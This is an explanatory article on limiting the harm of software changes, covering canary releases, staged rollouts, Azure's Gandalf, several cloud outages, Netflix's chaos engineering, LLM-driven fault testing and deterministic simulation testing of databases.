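Telemetry can show that a change is doing harm only after the change is running. Operators therefore release most changes to a few servers or users first, watch the telemetry, and extend the release to more if nothing looks wrong. This limits how many people a change reaches before operators discover any effects they couldn't predict.

### Releasing a change in stages

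A canary is a small part of the system that receives a change first, named after the caged birds that miners carried to detect dangerous gases. In a staged rollout, the change then goes to larger and larger groups, for example 1% of servers, then 5%, then 25%, then all of them. Operators leave a waiting period, often called bake time, between stages so that slower problems can appear.

A feature flag separates installing code from using it. Engineers install the new code everywhere with the flag off, so servers skip it, and then turn the flag on for one group of users after another. If something goes wrong, they can turn the flag off within seconds, while reinstalling the previous version may take hours. But 20 on/off flags have more than a million combinations, too many to test, so teams usually delete a flag once its feature works for everyone.

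Operators can also divide a service into cells, which are complete, independent copies that each serve a fixed group of customers. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays inside one of them harms 5% of customers, whether or not a release caused it. Each cell needs its own spare capacity, which costs more than a shared reserve. The protection disappears if all the cells receive the same new setting at once.

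Canary releases, staged rollouts and feature flags all limit the blast radius, the share of users, machines or regions that one change can harm. If a change breaks every request it touches and engineers take ten minutes to notice and reverse it, releasing it everywhere would use up ten of the 52.56 minutes of downtime that a 99.99% target allows in a year. In a 1% canary, the same ten minutes are equivalent to six seconds of complete outage.

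### Canary analysis

To judge a canary, engineers compare it with a control group of similar servers that run the old version at the same time. Comparing it with its own earlier performance could mislead them, because errors may rise every evening regardless of the software version. Ideally they restart the control servers too, since a newly restarted server has empty caches and is slow for a while on any version.

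The comparison is a statistical test of whether the two groups fail at the same rate. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail. If the canary is no worse, about 100 of its 100,000 requests should fail, and the count will usually fall between 80 and 120. A count of 150 is strong evidence of a defect, but 105 is well within normal variation.

Rare defects need large samples. If a defect breaks a fraction p of requests, independently of one another, the probability that n canary requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability has to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

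n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A canary needs about 300,000 requests to be likely to hit a defect that breaks 1 request in 100,000. If a service handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary, reaching that number takes 8 hours and 20 minutes.

Even that is optimistic, because a single failure stands out only when nothing else is failing. At the normal rate of 0.1%, the canary's 300,000 requests include about 300 ordinary failures, and nobody would notice the three that the defect adds. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.101%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the canary needs about 108 million requests, which would take four months. Sorting failures by error message helps a great deal, because 300,000 requests may be enough again if the defect produces a message that never appears in the control group.

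Operators can often tolerate missing a defect this rare, unless each failure destroys somebody's data. The defect would cause a tenth of the failures that a 99.99% target allows.

False alarms are also a problem. If engineers test 100 unrelated measurements and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a harmless release has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one test. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but let more real defects through.

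### Conditions that a canary never meets

The formula assumes that the canary runs under the same conditions as the rest of the system. If the condition that triggers a defect never occurs in the canary, p is zero there, and the probability of missing the defect is 1 no matter how large n is.

A canary release can miss defects that take time to show. If a new version leaks 100 megabytes of memory an hour, a server with 5 gigabytes to spare will run out after about two days, so a one-hour canary will pass even if it handles a billion requests. A canary can also miss a defect if the customers who get the new version first don't use the affected feature. Customers on a free plan, for example, may never use a feature that only businesses can buy. Some defects appear only under heavy load, like the one in Microsoft's gateways in November 2026, and others may appear only with an input that nobody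 has sent yet.

Sending the canary more of the same traffic doesn't help with any of these. Engineers have to include different hardware, customers and busy periods in the early stages, or create the unusual conditions deliberately. Both require some idea of which conditions matter.

### Gandalf at Microsoft Azure

In a very large system, a canary's errors may come from somebody else's change. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors deployments in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which had more than 300 of them a day at the time. About 45% of Azure's clusters, or groups of servers, received several deployments in one day. Each change passed through a test stage, a canary and a pilot before it reached production, where it went to lightly used regions before busier ones.

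Gandalf decides whether to stop a rollout in three steps:

1. It sorts error messages into types and forecasts how often each should occur in an hour, using the previous 30 days. It marks a count as abnormal if it is more than four standard deviations from the forecast. With over 2,000 types, even this strict threshold would produce about three false anomalies a day if the counts followed a normal distribution.
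2. It works out which deployment to blame. Each fault on a server counts as a vote for the changes that the server had recently received, and as a veto against those it received only afterwards.
3. It estimates whether the harm is serious enough to stop the rollout, using a classifier trained on past cases. The classifier considers how many servers, clusters and customers the fault affects.

With P votes and B vetoes, the score in the second step depends on:

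log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

An update with 40 votes and 2 vetoes gets log(13), or about 2.6. With 35 vetoes instead of 2, it gets log(1/6), or about −1.8, because the faults were nearly as common before the update as after it. Gandalf calculates this score over several periods and gives the most weight to faults soon after a deployment. It also rules out an update if too many of the faulty servers never received it.

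A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Most catastrophic problems at Azure appeared within an hour, but Li and colleagues describe one fault that was discovered more than 32 hours after the deployment.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in data-plane rollouts, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before production. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through. In the control plane, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 deployments. Two were false, and it missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of the 39 real problems, a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The paper reports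 99.8%, which looks like the share of approved deployments that were sound.

Gandalf more than halved the time a rollout took to reach all of Azure, partly because teams no longer had to clear each suspicious alert by email. It also sometimes caught faults that experts had dismissed. One team overrode an alarm because the errors were in a different component and, in the team's experience, were unrelated to its update. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot stage, and the team found that the update had caused the errors. The study had no comparison group, though, so it doesn't show how many of the 155 failures Azure's older checks would have caught.

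Gandalf covered 23 components at the time, and a safeguard can catch only the bad changes that pass through it. In October 2025 an incompatible configuration spread worldwide through Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering websites from servers near their users. Microsoft then blocked configuration changes for about a week while it added protections. According to Microsoft, one of these, the "Food Taster", is a sacrificial process on each server that tries every new configuration before the process that serves customers does. It should catch configurations that crash the software immediately, but it will probably miss those that do harm only under real traffic.

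Facebook has had a similar coverage problem. Its engineers were already changing the site's configuration thousands of times a day in 2015, according to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, Colyer's (2015) summary of the company's paper on its configuration tools. In Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an engineer describes spending several years extending a single protection mechanism to more of those changes.

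### Changes that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks, regularly receives data files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In tests and in the first live files, field 21 held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. When a new file required a specific match in that field, the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. The program that validated the file had approved it because it expected the sensor to supply 21 values.

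CrowdStrike tested new sensor code extensively before release, but it did not stage the rollout of these data files. CrowdStrike (2024) says that it relied on the original tests, the validator and the success of earlier files, but none of the earlier files had used field 21, so their success was no evidence about it. A canary release to a handful of machines would have exposed the fault, because an affected machine crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows, which put p close to 1. CrowdStrike has since added canaries, staged rollouts and waiting periods, and customers can choose when to receive the files.

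Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers tried to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They needed Cloudflare's firewall to examine more of each request, so they began raising a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte in stages. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

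To do this they used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty firewall rule. Nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The killswitch skipped the rule correctly, but code in Cloudflare's older proxy then looked for the rule's results and failed. The bug had existed for many years, according to Cloudflare (2025). Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Nearly every request to an affected site failed, so a canary that included a few of these sites would have exposed the problem.

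The engineers had staged the rollout of the change they thought was risky, but had sent the other to everyone at once because they thought it was harmless. Operators stage rollouts because they can't reliably predict a change's effects, and deciding which changes can safely skip the stages requires that same prediction.

A staged rollout failed to catch the faulty code behind Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprinted Google's account in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to that account, the fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is within the customer's limits. Google added a new check to the program on 29 May and released it region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout, so no region executed it.

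Two weeks later somebody added such a policy, with some fields unintentionally blank. Limits apply worldwide, so Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly everywhere. The regions were supposed to be separate, with their own servers and databases, but they all received the same policy data.

Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. The code included a "red button" to disable the new check, and the engineers had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. In the large Iowa region, the restarting programs overloaded a database by all reading from it at once, so full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

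According to Ventrata's copy of the report, Google believes it would have caught the problem in staging if the code had been behind a feature flag. That would have happened only if someone had tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on for a small group. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before the first such policy arrived, the result would have been the same. Copying global data in steps, as Google has promised to do, is a better remedy because only the first region to receive the policy would have crashed.

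Flags can also be set wrongly. On 19 May 2025 a configuration change mistakenly turned one off, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). The checks that should have forced a gradual rollout did not activate. Cheap virtual machines that Google was reclaiming got stuck as they shut down, and the backlog slowed the creation of other machines in two regions. The disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Reversing the change took only 26 minutes, but engineers didn't begin until more than six hours after the first alert because they didn't know what to roll back.

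### Fast global channels

Operators could remove this risk by staging every change, but they keep fast channels mainly for security. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against every server that lacks the fix. In early 2018 Azure had to update millions of servers quickly to protect them against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. CrowdStrike's data files and Cloudflare's bot-detection files are also urgent. Customers expect speed too, and a security rule they create at Cloudflare reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Engineers also need a fast way to undo mistakes. In the December outage, Cloudflare's correction took about a minute to reach its whole network.

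Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concedes that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. Very short stages may be a reasonable compromise. An operator could send a security fix to 1% of servers for five minutes, to 10% for five more, and then to the rest. This schedule would delay the fix by ten minutes for most users, and would probably have stopped both the CrowdStrike update and Cloudflare's December change, which set off automatic alerts after three minutes. Stages this short would miss a slow memory leak, but the operator may reasonably accept that risk for an urgent fix.

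Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if the service's health metrics worsen. Teams can add any kind of setting to it, including the type involved in December. If a new configuration is unreadable, Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good one where possible.

Cloudflare has also begun dividing services into cells. Its Workers system, which runs customers' programs, has separate copies for different groups of customers, including one that serves only those on the free plan. New versions go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. In one week in 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 such deployments. It expects a bad change to Workers to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it, but it has not published how often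 this has happened. Cloudflare also says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly.

### Changes that engineers cannot simply undo

Staged release depends on being able to reverse a change, which gets harder as the change gets older. Constantin reports that after Microsoft's November 2026 outage, company executive Charles Lamanna said its usual rollback, "flighting" (staged release) and feature flags could not quickly reverse the July update that had caused the outage. Microsoft attributes the slow recovery to the time it took to find the defect, restart each affected server before and after the fix, and reach so many servers.

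When a service fails minutes after a release, engineers can undo the release without first diagnosing the failure. If a defect surfaces three months after its release, the cause is harder to identify, because a team that releases daily would have around a hundred newer versions to check. Going back to the version before the defect would also remove every later improvement and security fix, and may break other services that have come to rely on the newer behaviour. The team has probably deleted the original feature flag too. Engineers therefore usually have to diagnose an old defect and write a new fix.

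Some changes are irreversible from the start, because restoring the old code does not restore the data. Suppose a shop's software stores prices in dollars, and a new version converts them to cents. If engineers restore the old version, it will read the price of a $20 item as $2,000. A canary may not limit the damage, because even if only 1% of the servers run the new version, they can convert every price in the shop if they share a database with the rest.

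Engineers can make such a change in reversible steps. They first add a separate field for the price in cents and have the software write both values. Then they gradually switch the servers to reading the new field. They delete the old field only after a long wait, and until then they can switch back to it. This takes more storage and several releases instead of one. It also doesn't work for actions outside the system, such as sending an email to a customer.

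A change that deletes data can also be hard to identify when the failure comes later. In one case at Azure, an update to an agent, a small helper program, accidentally deleted an important folder but caused no immediate faults. A customer's later operating system update on a virtual machine failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update. Even if Gandalf had identified the agent update as the cause, reinstalling the agent's previous version would not necessarily have restored the folder.

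## Chaos engineering: causing failures on purpose in production

A canary cannot expose a defect if its trigger never occurs while the canary is running, but engineers can cause the trigger themselves. In chaos engineering, they deliberately break part of a live system, usually for a small share of users, to find out whether the rest keeps working. Company-wide disaster drills apply the same idea on a much larger scale, but far less often.

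Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, set out the method from their work at the video-streaming company Netflix. A full experiment has five parts:

- a measure of normal behaviour, called the steady state, such as the number of people who start a video each second;
- a hypothesis that this measure will hold during a particular fault;
- the fault itself, which engineers inject on purpose;
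- a control group of users who do not get the fault;
- a rule for stopping early if users suffer too much.

For example, Netflix's bookmarks service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning. The hypothesis is that people whose bookmarks fail will start as many videos as people in the control group.

A chaos experiment runs the same software in both groups and changes only the conditions, whereas a canary release compares two versions of the software. A load test adds work without introducing a fault, to find out how much the system can handle. Switching off a random server and waiting for complaints does introduce a fault, but without the prediction and control group that a chaos experiment has.

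### From Chaos Monkey to controlled experiments

Netflix began with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen live servers during the working day, while engineers are standing by (Netflix, 2011). The company compared it to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to practise changing it. Engineers knew that Chaos Monkey would shut down their servers, and according to Basiri and colleagues, they came to design every service to survive this. Later exercises simulated the loss of a zone (Chaos Gorilla) and of a whole region (Chaos Kong).

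Slow services were harder to simulate safely. *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) describes Latency Monkey, a program that delayed responses between services, as too dangerous to use. Netflix then built a tool that attaches an instruction to a chosen request. Programs that handle the request read the instruction and fail or delay the call it names. Engineers could now limit a fault to a single account, but some problems appear only when many calls fail, and injecting that many faults risks hurting customers.

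Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe Netflix's answer, the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). Suppose the service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers. An experiment then works like this:

1. ChAP creates two small copies of the calling service, with two servers each.
2. It picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% for the control group, and sends each group's requests to its own copy.
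3. It makes every call to bookmarks fail for the experimental group only.
4. It counts successful and failed video starts every second, and stops the experiment if the experimental group does much worse.
5. Afterwards, the program that Netflix uses to judge canaries compares the two groups.

The separate copies make the effect easier to see because every call to bookmarks from the two dedicated servers fails, as it would in a real outage. If the failing calls were spread over all 180 servers, only about 1% of each server's calls to bookmarks would fail, and the strain might not show. But ChAP would probably miss a retry storm in a database that all users share, because only 1% of them would be causing extra work.

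One experiment added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. The calling program had a limited number of threads, each able to wait for one reply at a time. With ten threads, Netflix's default, a program can make 500 calls a second if each takes 20 milliseconds, but only 11 if each takes 900. The program ran out of threads and began giving users a standard fallback response. The engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout. In other experiments they found other badly set timeouts, and services that were more important than their owners had intended. Basiri and colleagues do not say how many experiments it took to find these problems.

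### Choosing among the combinations

Many single faults do no harm because the system has a backup, so engineers also need to test combinations. The number of ways to choose k services out of n is:

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

A system with 1,000 services has 499,500 pairs of services and about 166 million triples. At 100 experiments a day, testing every pair would take almost 14 years and testing every triple more than 4,500, by which time the system would be very different. If each service can either fail or become slow, each pair requires four experiments instead of one.

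Chaos Monkey chooses faults at random, which is simple and requires no knowledge of the system, but is unlikely to produce a rare combination of faults. Experts can test the faults they suspect, but they have to do so for every service, and they miss any they haven't thought of.

Netflix also tried scoring. Few teams ran experiments by themselves, so the company built Monocle, which generates them automatically. It multiplies numbers for how often requests trigger a call, how many retries the call allows, whether the call has a wrapper that can supply a fallback, and how many other components are involved. A wrapped call gets 100 points and an unwrapped one gets 1. If half of all requests trigger a wrapped call, which is worth 1,000 points, and it allows one retry and involves one other component, the score is:

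100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000

Monocle triples this score for an experiment in which the call fails outright, and runs the highest-scoring experiments first. It skips any that are predicted to harm users, such as failing a call that has no fallback. Skipping these makes sense because engineers already know what would happen, but it means Monocle tests only faults the system is supposed to survive.

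### Lineage-driven fault injection

In 2015 Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein proposed lineage-driven fault injection, a systematic way to choose which combinations of faults to inject. The method starts from a good outcome and injects only faults that could have prevented it, according to a passage quoted in MaisonBisson's *Improving automated fault injection*.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastFI*, give an example from a test shop, which in simplified form works as follows. A shopping-cart page needs the cart service (A) and a list of products. The list comes from the catalogue (B) or, if the catalogue fails, from a default list (C). The page can therefore load by two routes, A with B or A with C. To stop it, faults have to break both routes:

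(A or B) and (A or C)

The smallest solutions are A alone, and B and C together. The three services can fail in seven combinations, but only these two need testing, because failing B or C alone leaves a working route, and every larger combination contains one of the two solutions.

The 2015 prototype worked only on programs written in a special research language. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues adapted it to Netflix by using traces of live requests (*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, 2016). A normal trace of the cart page would show A and B but not C, because the fallback did not run. The method would then predict that failing B breaks the page. When engineers test this and the page still loads, the new trace shows C. The method adds the new route to its model and never again proposes failing B alone, so even an experiment that finds no weakness rules out other experiments.

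The method requires repeating a request with different faults, which Netflix couldn't do because its software and its users' data kept changing. The researchers treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats. They judged success by reports from viewers' devices, since servers sometimes sent a success code with an error. Some faults also stopped the devices from reporting, so the researchers counted a missing report as a failure.

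They tried the method on the request that starts the Netflix application and loads the first list of videos. This request involves about 100 services, according to Alvaro and Andrus in *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, combinations of services that could fail. Just under 200 experiments covered all the combinations that the method classed as relevant. The experiments revealed 11 new critical failures that could prevent people from watching, several of which required more than one fault.

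That is a large reduction, but it covers only one type of request and services that fail outright. Alvaro and Andrus left the effects of event order for future work. The trial also did not measure how many of the 11 failures Netflix's own engineers would have found in 200 attempts.

Larger requests are still difficult. Tan and colleagues calculate that for a request with four alternative routes of 30 calls each, a standard solver needs more than 45 hours to find the combinations. If the routes share no calls, each smallest combination takes one call from every route, so there are 30⁴, or 810,000, of them. Earlier methods fixed the maximum number of faults in advance, and a limit of three would miss all of them. FastFI uses a faster solver and adjusts the limit as results come in. It cut the total time for fault injection by an average of 76% on four test applications, but running 810,000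 experiments on live users would still be impractical.

### Load tests with live traffic

Facebook applied similar safeguards to load testing. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that tests data centres by sending them more of Facebook's live user traffic. It uses live traffic because artificial traffic quickly becomes unrealistic as users and software change.

According to a detailed summary of the paper, also titled *Kraken* (2016), Kraken first raises the load in steps of about 15%, because bigger jumps can overwhelm caches. It checks response times, error rates and other measures between steps. When any measure nears its limit, Kraken cuts the steps to as little as 1%, and it stops when one reaches its limit. Early tests stopped at about 70% of the data centres' theoretical capacity. After engineers fixed the bottlenecks the tests exposed, later tests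 routinely passed 90%. Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that Facebook improved its use of hardware by over 20% in three years.

Kraken is designed to stop before the system becomes unhealthy. It can therefore show how much load a data centre can handle, but not whether the data centre would recover from a metastable failure at higher load.

### Experiments with language models

The apps of the ride-hailing company Uber have 61 critical tasks, such as requesting a trip, which can work differently in each city. Testing them in 50 cities with seven faults would take 21,350 tests, and ordinary test scripts break whenever a screen's layout changes. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to operate the apps instead. The model reads each screen and chooses what to tap, while another system makes less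 important services fail. Uber runs every test a second time without the fault, to rule out unrelated problems.

In more than 180,000 runs, Uber found 23 weaknesses that its other tests had missed. That is about one for every 7,800 runs, though many runs were nightly repeats. Twelve of the weaknesses were severe enough to stop people from requesting trips or ordering food. In about 70% of the weaknesses, a supposedly non-critical service broke a critical task. In one case, a service with the lowest priority took down an important payments feature. The median weakness took 64 days to fix, partly because it was not yet affecting customers.

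Uber's engineers still choose which types of fault to inject and which services to target. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a tool built at the Japanese company NTT in which language models do nearly everything. They define normal behaviour, propose a fault, write the tests, analyse the results and change the tested system's configuration until it passes. A cycle took 11 minutes and cost $0.21 for a tiny web server, compared with 25 minutes and $0.84 for an online shop. ChaosEater fixed the web server's weakness in all five attempts and the shop's in four out of five.

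The researchers had left both weaknesses there on purpose. The web server was set never to restart after a crash, and part of the shop had no spare copy. Both were simple enough for a fixed checklist to catch. ChaosEater used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models could probably handle harder cases. However, Kikuta and colleagues limit the tool to development environments for safety.

Language models can also invent faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by language models with faults from fixed rules in OpenStack, free software for running a cloud. The models' faults caused a wider range of failures, but those from rules were easier to control and repeat. The paper suggests turning the models' most useful faults into new rules.

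### Does passing an experiment build confidence?

Basiri and colleagues say that chaos engineering is meant to build confidence that a system can withstand turbulent conditions. Passing an experiment shows only that the system tolerated the injected faults at that load on that day.

Passing these experiments is weak evidence about other faults. If engineers test 300 randomly chosen pairs of failures and every test passes, the canary formula n ≈ 3/p gives them 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs are dangerous. With 1,000 services, that could still leave almost 5,000 dangerous pairs. Monocle doesn't choose its experiments at random, so they don't support even this estimate.

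A service can also fail in a way that engineers did not inject. In one Netflix experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system handled them. But Netflix also had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

Old results also become less reliable as the system changes, as Basiri and colleagues acknowledge, so Netflix repeats experiments automatically. If each week's changes had a 2% chance of breaking a fallback, one that passed a test a year ago would have only a 35% chance of having stayed intact.

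Many practitioners reply that experiments are valuable mainly for what engineers learn, rather than for a passing result. In SE Radio's *Aaron Rinehart on Security Chaos Engineering* (2021), Rinehart argues that engineers learn how their systems really work through surprises. A failed experiment surprises them while they are at work and can stop the fault. Jones, who helped build ChAP, has emphasised the work before and after an experiment, when engineers examine their mental models and share what they know. Netflix has some evidence for this, since its engineers noticed inconsistent timeouts when it collected the information that Monocle needed, before they had run any experiment. Chaos Monkey also gives engineers useful practice whether or not losing a particular server causes trouble.

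This reply is convincing about learning, but it weakens the case for automation, because engineers may learn little from experiments that software designs and runs. It also doesn't show that the learning prevents outages. Netflix's papers describe weaknesses that the experiments found but don't report whether any outages were avoided.

### Risk to users

The users in a live experiment don't choose to take part. For a video service, the harm can be very small because, as with a 1% canary, a few minutes of failure for a small share of users is equivalent to only seconds of complete outage.

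Averages are less reassuring when one failure can seriously hurt somebody. Marcano and colleagues point out that an experiment could leave an Uber rider stranded in the street, so Uber injects faults only into requests from test accounts. This protects customers, but it cannot show what happens when thousands of real users retry at once.

Even Netflix has trouble detecting faults that affect only a small group of viewers. If a fault stopped everyone with a rare brand of television from watching, the total number of video starts might not visibly change. Netflix could include more of these viewers in its experiments, but it has been reluctant to because they would then bear more of the risk.

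Fault-injection tools can have bugs of their own. Netflix put its fault-injection code in a library that its applications share, and Hochstein's slides include an error log from a bug in that library. Hochstein warns that such code needs very good tests because a mistake in it can affect every application at once.

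## Deterministic simulation testing

A chaos experiment controls one fault and leaves everything else to chance, including the order in which messages arrive. Some defects, such as the race condition that emptied DynamoDB's address record in October 2025, do harm only when events happen in one rare order. Engineers who repeat the same steps will probably get a different order and see nothing wrong. *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* describes a bug in the MongoDB database that appeared once in tens of thousands of hours of stress testing.

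Deterministic simulation testing makes such failures more frequent and lets engineers repeat them exactly. Engineers run the real program in a simulated environment where they control every source of randomness. Unlike fault injection in production, this puts no users at risk, so engineers can make the faults as severe as they like.

### One process and one seed

Programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. For a replicated database, which keeps copies of its data on several servers, a simulation test works like this:

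1. Engineers run all the database's replicas and some artificial clients inside one process on one machine. Only one of them acts at a time, and a scheduler chooses which goes next.
2. They replace the clock, network and disks with simulated versions. When every program is waiting, the simulated clock jumps to the next event, so a 30-second timeout takes almost no real time.
3. Every choice left to chance, such as how long a message takes, comes from one generator started from a single seed.
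4. The simulator drops messages, corrupts disks and crashes servers while the clients keep sending requests.
5. Throughout the run, it checks invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever happens, such as "no confirmed payment is lost".
6. If an invariant fails, engineers run the same software with the same seed. Every event happens again in the same order, and this time they can watch closely.

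The replay is exact only while the software stays the same. If a fix changes how many random numbers the program uses, the old seed produces a different run. A clean run with the old seed is therefore weak evidence that the fix works, and engineers need to try many new seeds too.

Suppose a database loses a confirmed payment only if a message is late, a server crashes and a disk write fails during the same operation. If each happens once in 1,000 operations, independently of the others, the chance that all three coincide is:

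(1/1,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000

A test of a million operations has a 0.1% chance of meeting this coincidence. A live database that handles 1,000 operations a second would meet it about every twelve days. If the simulator makes each fault happen once in ten operations, the chance becomes:

(1/10)³ = 1 in 1,000

The canary formula now gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure within about 3,000 simulated operations. Real faults are often not independent. One failing power supply can cause all three, so the live database may lose payments more often than first calculated.

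### Invariants instead of predictions

To write an ordinary test, an engineer has to imagine a situation and predict the right result. An invariant is a condition that should hold in every situation, so the simulator can generate the situations instead. One test of the database FoundationDB arranges records in a ring, each pointing to the next. Transactions then rearrange the records in ways that should always leave a complete ring. If two transactions interfere with each other, the ring may break. A program can detect that by following the pointers, so nobody has to predict which transactions will collide.

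Invariants can be too weak. For example, a database that refuses every payment still satisfies the invariant that no confirmed payment is ever lost. Engineers therefore need both safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens), such as every request getting an answer as long as most replicas are running.

Simulation can therefore give engineers evidence about interactions that nobody has thought through, but only if somebody writes invariants that fail when something is wrong and the simulated world resembles the real one. Most of Microsoft's load tests before the November 2026 outage did not meet the second condition because they ran on the wrong hardware.

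### Databases built for simulation

FoundationDB's engineers wrote the simulator before the database, according to *Is Something Bugging You* (2024). For the first 18 months they built the database entirely in simulation, without sending a real network packet (*Correct and robust, choose both*). FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes tens of thousands of simulations a night. The developers also held an informal contest to design the faults that exposed the most difficult bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of servers one by one, then restores them in a different random order.

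The developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours, or about 114 million years on one processor. This is more than the time actually spent, because the estimate allows for faults being much more frequent in simulation than in reality. They do not publish the calculation. They also test on real hardware.

TigerBeetle, a newer database for financial transactions, has a simulator called the VOPR. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) claims that the simulator covers in minutes scenarios that would take months to occur in live use. The simulator checks each replica's internal state as well as the answers that clients receive. Replicas should end up with byte-for-byte identical files, so whenever a replica commits a request, the simulator compares it with the same request on the others. The live database runs versions of these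 checks that need less computation. A replica that fails one shuts itself down, so users may lose access for a while but do not get wrong data.

Another check is that a replica whose own log is intact can restart without help from the others. If every replica waited for help after a power cut, none would start, much as in the naming-service loop.

### Jepsen's test of TigerBeetle

These accounts come from the developers, but TigerBeetle also paid Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, to examine its software. For *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) ran real clusters of three to six servers, injected faults and compared nearly every answer with a separate model of what the database should do. The tests found seven crashes and two safety problems, one of them trivial.

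The serious bug caused queries to omit results. A search for transfers that matched two conditions returned one transfer instead of nine. Four of TigerBeetle's random-testing programs, including the VOPR, ran queries, but none had found the bug. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that two of the programs never combined conditions, while the other two generated matching records next to one another to make the answers easier to check. The faulty code ran only when the database had to skip over records that did not match, so running more seeds would not have helped. After engineers switched to random records and a more detailed model of the right answers, the test reproduced the bug easily.

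In other cases the simulated world did not match the real one. The VOPR corrupted whole sectors of a disk, which TigerBeetle detected and repaired, so these tests missed a bug that a smaller fault exposed. When Kingsbury flipped a single bit in an unused part of a sector, the repair did not start and the server crashed. TigerBeetle also had no random tests of upgrades between versions, and three of the crashes involved upgrades.

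Stopping one server in a three-server TigerBeetle cluster raised response times from at most 50 milliseconds to around 100 seconds, and they stayed there for more than 15 minutes. A liveness property that only requires an eventual answer would allow this. TigerBeetle has since started testing performance in its simulations and has used them to improve how it handles a failed server.

Even so, Kingsbury found that later versions appeared to keep TigerBeetle's main promise, that confirmed operations behave as if they had happened one at a time, in real-time order. Kingsbury gives much of the credit to simulation and TigerBeetle's other tests, but the report has no comparison with a similar database developed without simulation, so we can't tell from it how much of that credit simulation deserves. Kingsbury also warns that this kind of testing can prove the presence of bugs "but not their absence".

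### Simulating the whole machine

FoundationDB and TigerBeetle were designed to run in a simulator, but most software reads the real clock and uses several processor cores at once. Antithesis, a company co-founded by a former FoundationDB engineer, simulates the computer instead. Pshenichkin's *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* describes how a customer's whole system runs inside one virtual machine on one processor core. The machine's clock depends on the work the software has done, not on real time. This was hard to build, partly because Intel's counters miscount about one instruction in a trillion. Whenever the software takes in new input, Antithesis can branch from that point and try a different continuation without starting again.

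Developers of etcd, the database in which the server-management system Kubernetes keeps its data, tried the service in 2025. etcd's *Autonomous Testing of etcd's Robustness* reports 830 hours of testing that simulated 4.5 years of use. The tests found every old bug the developers had included as a check. They also found two new bugs in etcd that its own tests had missed, and a mistake in those tests. The developers call one new bug critical, although they rate neither above medium impact in their table. At MongoDB, according to Jesse, Antithesis reliably found the rare replication bugs in about 24 hours. Both accounts come from customers, and neither covers bugs the service missed.

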